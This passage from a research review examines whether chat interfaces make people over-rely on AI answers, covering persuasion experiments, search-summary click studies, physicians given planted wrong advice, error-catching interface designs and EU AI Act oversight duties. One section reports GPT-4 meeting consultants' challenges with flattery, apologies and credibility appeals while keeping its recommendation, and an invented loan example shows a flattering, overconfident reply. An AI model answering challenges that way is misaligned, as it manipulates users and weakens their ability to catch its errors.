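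Other results also fit the effort explanation. When Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen, nearly everyone opened some of it. But effort alone does not easily explain why chat users in the housing search opened the full list less often, since both interfaces offered it. Perhaps the chat made an error seem less likely, so checking seemed less worthwhile.

### Evidence that drops out of view

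A chat usually answers the question asked, while a table keeps other facts on the screen. If a loan officer asks about an applicant's income, the reply may never mention an earlier default. The officer then has no reason to ask about it, accepts the recommendation and makes an error of omission. On a dashboard, the officer might notice the default.

Lost evidence cannot be the whole explanation for over-reliance. If it is a cause, keeping the full data beside the chat should help people notice errors. Presenting the same facts in a chat or on a page should also make no difference, but Anderl and colleagues found that people were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate answers in speech than on a page, even though the wording was identical.

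Differences in what information people can see may explain much of what happens when one product replaces another. In Spatharioti and colleagues' car-buying task, for example, only search users could see several sources. But in Marusich and colleagues' study, written explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions even when people could see the full table. In the restaurant experiment, adding the listing to the phone call made people less wary of the missing hygiene grade.

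### A conversation, a human partner or better arguments?

Persuasion experiments help separate the effects of dialogue from those of seeming human. But they measure whether people change their minds when an AI argues with them, not whether people notice errors in answers they asked for. The content also differed between formats, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of form.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations about British politics with a static 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, a gain of about 3 to 3.6 percentage points. But the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which gave the AI time to make more arguments.

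Across the AI's persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. At that rate, 10 to 12 extra claims would account for the whole advantage of conversation, though the claims may not have caused the gain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed possible causes one at a time. Its 2,193 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and most then discussed it with an AI that argued against it. The table shows how far their belief fell on a 100-point scale.

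| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | Full dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Full dialogue | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message | 11.8 |
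| Second | Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

When told only to inform, the AI built much less rapport than in the full dialogue but changed beliefs roughly as much. Without facts or reasoning, it built as much rapport as in the full dialogue but had about a third of the effect on beliefs. These results are good evidence that rapport was not the main cause of the change in beliefs. Rapport could still have helped a little, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more.

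A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, because at 58% the dialogue would be about 70% more persuasive than the message.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. A dialogue reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a static, untailored list of known facts, and the list did only about a point better than an unrelated chat. Together, the two papers suggest that answering a person's own reasons matters more than taking turns, although the theories and the available evidence differed.

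In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) varied how human the AI seemed. They told some of the 955 participants they were talking to an AI and the rest they were talking to an expert, and gave the AI either a neutral or a human-like tone. Neither change made a significant difference. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% described the partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

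Social-response theory holds that people treat machines and humans alike. The label result does not refute it, but the tone result is harder to reconcile with it, because stronger social cues should produce a stronger social response.

Beliefs about the source can matter in other ways. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people given the stronger of two treatments rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI, not because of it.

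### Separating the remaining explanations

The effort of checking is the best-supported explanation, at least where people can verify an answer. Missing information is also a plausible explanation when a chat hides facts that a dashboard would show. The evidence is largely against the idea that people trust a chatbot more simply because it seems human, but they may trust it more because the conversational format leads them to expect a truthful and cooperative speaker. Fluency does not account for the difference between chat and page, and the illusion of understanding has yet to be tested directly.

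One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Participants would see the same answers, some of them wrong, as chat replies or static text. The full data would be beside the answer, one click away or several screens away, and the bonus for a correct decision would be small or large.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Social response | People accept more wrong answers in the chat, wherever the data are |
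| Cost of checking | People accept more wrong answers as the data get harder to reach, and fewer when the bonus is large |
| Lost evidence | People catch more errors with the data beside the answer than one click away, even when the bonus is large |

Before participants decide whether to accept the answer, the researchers could also ask half of them to explain in their own words why it follows from the data. If an illusion of understanding contributes to over-reliance, these participants should become less confident and accept fewer wrong answers.

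## Do the effects appear in everyday and professional use?

Most of the experiments so far paid online volunteers to do short tasks in which mistakes had only minor consequences for them. People at work have more to lose, which could make them check more, but they may also have less time and be used to a tool that is usually right. Evidence from real and realistic use shows that people often stop at an AI's answer without opening other pages, and that trained professionals adopt wrong advice. It does not establish that presentation was responsible, because the content or the task usually changed along with the presentation.

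### Fewer clicks when the answer comes first

In 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries above many of its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, which included 68,879 Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced a summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

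These figures alone don't show that the summaries reduced clicking. Google shows summaries more often for long searches and questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the same data for the type of search and for differences between users. The gap in clicking remained, but the researchers don't claim that the summaries caused it.

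*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides causal evidence that Google's AI summaries reduce clicks on ordinary results. In early 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned them to unchanged Google, Google with the summaries hidden, or AI Mode, Google's conversational search. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries were hidden. This is a 38% reduction, though Agarwal and Sen report 39.8% in a later account. Hiding the summaries did not change how people rated their searches.

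People in AI Mode clicked even less, but many left the study or found ways around the redirection. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to rely on AI.

A second randomised experiment, *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), had a different result for cited sources. It studied 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website in October and November 2024. Some saw the usual list of articles, and others saw an AI answer with links to up to five articles above the same kind of list.

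| What people did after a search | Google users, change with a summary (points) | Washington Post readers, change with an AI answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | −7 | −21 |
| Clicked a cited source | +1 | +14 |
| Ended the session | +10 | About 0 |

The Google column comes from Pew's data and shows an association, while the Post column shows the effect of random assignment. Post readers given AI answers also searched 29% more often and opened 6% more articles per person, so a direct answer doesn't have to end the search. But these readers were on a newspaper's website and may have wanted to read articles, whereas many Google users want a quick fact.

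None of these studies isolated the effect of presentation, because the summary also added an answer to the page. Fewer clicks also do not necessarily mean less checking. People given only a list of links often have to open one to find an answer, so their extra clicks may not be attempts to verify it. The researchers did not measure whether anyone noticed a mistake in a summary.

### Less questioning of finished-looking work

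Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, looked in conversations for signs that users were checking Claude's output. Its AI Fluency Index covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. The model Claude Sonnet 4 classified them by what users did. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact" such as a document, app or piece of code.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (points) |
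|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Revised the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

By a rough calculation, the standard error of each difference is at most about 1.5 points, so the last three are unlikely to be due to chance. These users also revised their work more often, so they were not simply less engaged. In the sample as a whole, people who revised were much more likely to question Claude's reasoning.

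One explanation is that people question a polished document less because it looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in these tasks, such as designing a screen, and that people may check the result elsewhere, for example by running the code. The index did not isolate the effect of presentation, because people who wanted a document had asked for something different from people who wanted a reply. A better test would give the same analysis to some people as a formatted report and to others as plain chat text.

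Both groups in this comparison used a chat. If polished output does discourage questions, a company could make over-reliance worse by replacing chat replies with well-designed reports.

### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

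About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a scoring system that gave physicians points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

| | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
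|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

The averages in the middle column include three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the reasoning score on the three flawed cases was about 62%. That is a large loss for people who had just learned to look for such errors and did not have to use the advice.

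The trial did not isolate presentation, because both groups got their advice in the same form. It shows the effect of wrong content, and a table with the same wrong diagnoses might have done as much harm. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language strengthens automation bias, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

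The cases were realistic but were written exercises. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence on language models and physicians comes from written cases or structured tasks. In a live consultation, a physician could ask the patient another question but would have less time to read.

### Consultants who challenged a chatbot

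Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it to justify itself, and the reply may be another argument for the same answer, whereas someone who doubts a figure in a table has to look for evidence elsewhere. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of this by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, who analysed 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees. The employees used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment.

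When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of arguments about its credibility, its logic and its partnership with them.

This is good evidence that a follow-up question can lead to persuasion instead of a correction. It fits the small ChatGPT study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in which follow-up prompts raised people's confidence more often than they lowered it. But Randazzo and colleagues had no group with a table or a static report, so they did not isolate the effect of presentation. Their record of GPT-4's tactics also does not show how many consultants would have rejected a wrong recommendation if GPT-4's replies had not defended it.

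Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, also objects that the model was old and that the business problem may not have had one correct answer. If it did not, GPT-4 was sometimes defending a reasonable position. Newer models may change their answers more easily when challenged, but a model that abandons right answers under pressure would be just as poor a check.

Many users never challenge a model's answers. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) quotes BCG analysts as saying that even participants warned about wrong answers from GPT-4 "did not challenge its output".

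### A false date in a research diary

One user's diary shows how a small error can persist despite frequent checking. In *Conversations over Clicks* (Kim, Kosakovsky Pond and MacNeil, 2025), the first author, a doctoral student who led the development of a chatbot, used one based on Llama 3 70B to learn about protein models. She kept the diary while sending it 92 queries in March and April 2025.

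She asked the chatbot how recent its training data were. It joked about being a llama and told her they ran to December 2022, but the correct date was December 2023. She accepted the answer and repeated it in her journal. Although some replies had contained information from 2023, she discovered the mistake only when she analysed her data later.

She made the mistake despite checking so many answers that she described the work as a fight with the chatbot. Its replies averaged about 208 words, six times the length of her queries. Kim and her co-authors blame the mistake on the chatbot's human-like manner, but fatigue could also explain it, as could the natural assumption that a system knows basic facts about itself. As a case report, the diary shows that an informed user can make such an error, but not how often this happens or whether a static page would have prevented it.

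### Who is more affected?

Expertise offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built the system's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
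|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than less experienced ones, but they still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

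The experienced radiologists seem to have been better at telling good suggestions from bad, though they could also have reached more of the right ratings without help. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to override algorithms, even more accurate ones, but distrust alone would not explain these results. It should have made the experienced radiologists do worse when the suggestions were right, and they did not.

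Expertise probably has to match the decision. Tutors in *AI Knows Best?* over-relied on written reasoning almost as much as people recruited online.

The evidence on AI literacy is mixed. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who knew more about chatbots recovered from wrong answers more often. But in Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians had 20 hours of training and planted errors still lowered their scores by many points. Because every physician had the training, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have lost more.

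In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, summaries reduced clicks more among older people and people comfortable with AI tools. This is more useful here than a general link between age and reliance because it concerns how much people's behaviour changed depending on which page they saw, although the behaviour measured was clicks rather than errors.

### Why a link with trust is not enough

People who trust AI more tend to follow it more. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in reliance (a correlation of about 0.5). This correlation does not mean that a chat that wins more trust must cause more over-reliance.

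A correlation between trust in AI and reliance on it does not show whether the format of an answer affects reliance. Suppose half of an assistant's users trust AI and accept 80% of its wrong answers, while the other half are wary and accept 40%. If these rates are the same for a chat and a table, trust predicts reliance well, but changing the format has no effect. If the chat raises both rates by 10 percentage points, trust still predicts reliance about as well, but the chat causes one extra mistake for every ten wrong answers. Telling these cases apart requires comparing people randomly assigned to the two formats.

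When researchers measure trust after the task, following an answer may also have raised trust rather than the other way round.

### Testing formats in a working product

The missing study would randomly vary the format of answers from an assistant that people already use, while keeping the content the same. It would count how many errors people catch before acting and how many correct answers they reject.

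Several studies from 2026 have some of these features. Lee and colleagues randomised what thousands of real readers saw, but one group got extra content, and they did not count errors. Barbu and colleagues kept the content much more constant by giving people with healthcare backgrounds the same heart-disease model and explanation methods through both a chat and a dashboard. The chat displayed results in fixed templates, so the language model could not reword them. But only five people took part. They saw strengths in both interfaces, and the three who were interviewed wanted a combination.

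*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) used planted errors in a simulated form for reporting illegal posts, modelled on Facebook's. Two kinds of AI assistance pointed to the same wrong legal provision but presented it differently. One gave arguments for and against the options, so the content differed too.

A full test would need many answers. Suppose people catch 50% of errors in a table and 40% in a chat. Researchers would need about 385 errors per format to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 7,700 answers per format, and more if each person contributes several answers. A search company or large newspaper could collect these quickly, but a single hospital department might need years.

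Planting errors in the assistant's answers would make the test faster, but it would be unethical if a missed error could reach a patient. Researchers could instead have experts audit a random sample of ordinary answers after people have used them, then check the records to see which of the assistant's mistakes those people had corrected.

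## Which interface designs help people catch errors?

People catch more of an AI's errors when the interface makes them think before they accept its answer. In the best-known test of this idea, however, overall accuracy did not improve, and when the AI was wrong, people using it still did worse than people who had no AI. Keeping the evidence beside the answer helps when the evidence is enough to settle the question. Tests of confidence displays, neutral wording and prompts to reflect are smaller or have mixed results.

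### Committing first, asking or waiting

Cognitive forcing functions come from fields such as medicine, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted them to AI advice. Their 199 US participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, gave reasons and was right on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

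Three designs were forcing functions. In the first, participants chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Some participants also answered questions without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
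|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the main carbohydrate source, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, a significant improvement. But people working without AI still found it far more often. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives designers no reason to prefer any one of them.

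The published averages also imply that forcing functions made people less accurate when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, people found the right ingredient in 72% of those cases when the suggestion appeared at once and in 67% with a forcing function, though chance could explain the 5-point loss. If the loss is real, forcing functions would do less well with a more accurate AI. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would catch 19 more errors per 1,000 answers but lose 45 more right answers. The trade would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 2.4 times as much harm as a lost right answer.

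### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

Buçinca and colleagues report in their abstract that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the direct comparisons support only part of this. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing functions as more complex than the simpler designs (2.95 against 2.64). Their ratings for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significantly lower, and they found the task about equally difficult with both kinds of design.

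The claim relies mainly on correlations. People who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong, but that could happen under any single design, because trusting people tend to accept more bad advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by how much they enjoy mental effort. Those who enjoy it more trusted and liked the forcing functions less than the simpler designs, while the others rated both kinds about equally. The researchers warn that forcing functions may mostly help people who already do well, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Only those who enjoy mental effort improved significantly on the full decision, which included the replacement, and the researchers report no direct test of whether the groups' gains differed.

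### Later evidence on who answers first

A later experiment shows that committing to an answer does not stop people from abandoning it. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Everyone answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, then saw it again with one of six kinds of support. In 203 cases the person was initially right and the AI was wrong, and in 94 of these (46%) the person switched to a wrong answer. Across all questions, people's accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although the AI was right about 78% of the time.

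The order in which people see information can still matter. *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries of product reviews and found that negative summaries shown before the reviews influenced people most. When people had read the reviews first, the summary often did not change their opinion. This favours showing a loan officer the file before the AI's verdict. But the study measured opinions rather than errors, and an officer who has already made up their mind may be as likely to ignore a correct verdict as a wrong one.

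### Keeping the record beside the chat

Figliè and colleagues recommend combining a chat with a graphical overview and evidence that people can verify. Their comparison of a chatbot with a dashboard gives designers a reason to consider this, but they did not test whether the combination works.

Other experiments suggest that visible evidence helps people catch errors when it shows whether an answer is correct, as with the mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study. It may not help when the evidence is inconclusive, as with the tables of personal facts in Marusich and colleagues' study.

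A general search tool may not be enough to help people catch errors. In *The Decision to Verify*, every question came with a button that opened Google's results. When the chatbot was wrong, people who visited more websites were not significantly more likely to find the right answer. This was a hard test for search, because the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict and took the wrong options from common misleading results. The links in the chatbot's own answers accounted for only about 1% of visits to ordinary websites.

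The same study found that people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. The association was significant when the chatbot was right (p = 0.019) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.329), so a second AI may have helped mainly by confirming right answers.

For a loan officer, a useful link leads from a number in the reply to the record it came from in the applicant's file. Law and colleagues built similar links for claims about data, but their system also marked the errors for people. To test the links fairly, researchers would need to leave the errors unmarked and count how many people find them.

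### Showing confidence selectively

If every answer carries a confidence score, people may stop reading the scores. A designer could instead show a warning only when confidence is low. One of Buçinca and colleagues' simpler designs did this by adding a percentage only when the AI's confidence in its suggestion was low. People did not do significantly better with it than with the same display without percentages. Spatharioti and colleagues had more success with red highlights alone, though under conditions that favoured the highlights.

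Chen, Luo and Sra compared confidence levels with other kinds of support, giving each to 18 people:

- a written explanation
- a visual explanation that highlighted parts of the meal image
- the AI's confidence, with an estimate of the user's own
- a request for users to state their own confidence and guess the AI's
- questions from the AI about its suggestion
- a chart of the AI's and the user's past performance

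Showing confidence levels worked best. Accuracy rose significantly in that group (p = 0.004), and people came to see the AI as more accurate, but their trust in it did not change significantly.

The comparison with the other five is much less clear. In their abstract, the researchers list written explanations and performance charts among the supports that significantly improved accuracy. In their results, they instead report a significant gain for visual explanations (p = 0.018) and only a borderline one for performance charts (p = 0.092). Their results on trust are also inconsistent. In the text, they attribute a significant loss of trust to the AI's questions, but in the table they list the same figures under the performance chart.

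The researchers tested each small group's gain separately, so they did not show that confidence levels work better than the other supports. The gain in accuracy with confidence levels also does not show that people caught more errors.

### Less human-like wording, or a choice of tone

Designers can remove praise, emojis and expressions of feeling without removing any information. Judging by the results of *The Decision to Verify*, a plainer tone probably makes people agree less with both right and wrong answers. This helps only if the chatbot is often wrong or its errors are serious.

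The researchers gave the neutral chatbot no instructions about style, yet people still found it fairly warm. A designer who wants an impersonal assistant may have to ask the model for one explicitly.

Another option is to let users set the tone, which would suit the differences in taste that Degachi and colleagues found. But people who choose a warm assistant may be the ones who already trust it most, in which case the setting would add warmth for the users most likely to miss errors. The experiments on warmth and personas cannot show whether this happens, because the researchers chose the assistant's style for each participant. A better test would give some people a tone control and others a fixed neutral tone, then count how many wrong answers each group accepts.

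### Prompting people to reflect

A system can also ask people to examine its reasoning. An evaluative chat designed by He and colleagues gave feedback on users' own reasons, but brought no significant gain over a plain scripted chat. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried more pointed questions on longer output in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

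The study's 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans each contained one deliberate error, such as a missing step, which the corresponding draft repeated. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback for the AI, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the error.

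People who examined assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than people who did the what-if exercise (p = 0.008). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective. But its results did not differ significantly from those of the group with no prompt, which is the comparison a designer needs when deciding whether to add a prompt.

A second analysis, which adjusts for the tasks and for differences between people, appears to contradict the first. In this analysis, people who examined assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people who had no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). It also reverses the order of all four groups and makes people seem more accurate on the plans with errors, although the raw figures show the opposite. The model may have predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the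 assumptions prompt roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback, which is stronger evidence for the prompt than the simple comparison gives. Otherwise, the prompt may have made feedback less accurate.

The prompts did not significantly increase the tasks' overall mental load. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, even though the combination did not significantly reduce missed errors. In separate interviews with 12 people, both exercises often led participants back to source material they had overlooked. That may be the most useful thing a prompt can do, since the evidence of an error is usually in that material rather than in the AI's draft.

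Other prompts show people how much they are borrowing. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) gave 47 people two writing tasks about a short story, with an AI suggestion for at least one of them. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote text that resembled it more closely in wording and sentiment. The researchers then built a writing tool that displays this similarity as the person types. Four students thought aloud while using it, and their comments suggest that it made them more aware of what they were reusing.

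No one has yet tested whether the tool helps writers catch errors. Welzel and Vincent made sure the AI's suggestions were accurate, so reusing them was not a mistake. A similarity score also doesn't measure whether a borrowed sentence is true. A writer who sees a high score might reword a false claim, which would lower the score but leave the error in place.

### A wrong loan verdict, redesigned

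An invented case shows how these designs might work together. An applicant earns €3,000 a month and wants a loan with monthly repayments of €1,400. Someone has entered her yearly income, €36,000, in the field for monthly income. The model therefore calculates that repayments would take about 4% of her income, when the true share is about 47%, and recommends approval.

In a confident chat reply, the loan officer reads that this is a great question, that the applicant is an excellent candidate and that she can easily afford the repayments. No figure in the reply looks wrong, and the applicant's payslip is on another screen.

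| Design choice | What the officer sees instead | Likely effect on this error |
|---|---|---|
| Commit first | The application and payslip, with a box for a provisional decision | The officer may work out that repayments would take nearly half her income |
| Record beside the chat | "4% of income", linked to the sum €1,400 ÷ €36,000 and shown next to the payslip | The two incomes visibly disagree |
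| Selective confidence | No warning, because the inflated income makes the model confident | None, or false reassurance |
| Neutral wording | "Model's verdict: approve" | One less reason to agree |
| Prompt to reflect | "This verdict assumes a monthly income of €36,000. Does the payslip agree?" | The officer checks the figure that is wrong |

The linked record and the prompt help the officer most in this case because they lead to the one document that contradicts the verdict. The confidence display doesn't help because it depends on the same wrong number. It would be more useful for an applicant unlike those in the model's training data, if the model's confidence fell in such cases.

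The redesign also takes extra time on every correct verdict. Because the system can't detect which figure is wrong, it would have to prompt officers about several, and they might start clicking through the questions without reading them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A bank could reserve the prompt for large loans, or for cases where the officer's provisional decision differs from the model's. The second rule would miss errors that the officer and the model share.

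Ghosh and colleagues' combined exercise suggests that more steps are not necessarily better. Before adopting all five, the bank could test them on old applications with planted errors and count both the wrong verdicts officers catch and the right ones they reject.

### Why keep the chat at all?

A bank that removed the chat to prevent over-reliance would lose real advantages, the first of which is that chat takes users less effort. *The Decision to Verify* cites two 2025 studies that compared chatbots with web search. In Kaiser and colleagues' study, chatbot users visited fewer websites with no loss in performance. In Liang and colleagues' study, people used both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. They performed about equally well with each, but the chat took less time and fewer clicks, and they were more satisfied with it.

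A conversational interface is also more accessible, because someone who does not know which chart to open can still ask a question. This should most help people with little data experience. Figliè and colleagues tested a similar idea and found that managers' self-reported data literacy did not reliably change how the two interfaces compared. Their participants were all industrial decision-makers, so a sample with a wider range of skills might give a different result.

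Conversation may also reduce under-reliance. People in *The Decision to Verify* were much less likely to accept a right answer if they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot, and a clear explanation might have persuaded some of them. In Kayser and colleagues' X-ray study, written explanations reduced under-reliance when the AI's answer was right but its explanation was poor. If a system is nearly always right and its mistakes are easy to reverse, a format that makes people more willing to accept its answers can be better.

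Chat mostly helps people find information, but it becomes risky when they accept a conclusion from it. An officer could therefore use chat to ask for an applicant's repayment history and still see the original record before deciding.

### What guidance and law ask for

Microsoft's guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* gives designers examples of hedged wording, including "I'm not sure, but it seems" and "I am 60% confident that". Microsoft bases the advice on Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment with medical questions. It also warns that remedies for over-reliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them in context with the system's actual users. Experiments support that warning, because hedges and stated confidence have had mixed results.

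In the European Union, the AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" uses of AI. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output too much, which the law calls automation bias.

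Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires something like a forcing function in one case, though it does not prescribe a layout. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as their face, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions apply in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The National Law Review reports that the first group includes credit assessment and that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the date from 2 August 2026. The rules will therefore likely apply to a European bank's loan model from the end of 2027.

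Awareness may be a weak safeguard, since errors in ChatGPT's advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the law's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A bank that buys a loan model, for example, decides how many applications each officer must handle in a day, which affects how long they have to check the model's verdict against the file.
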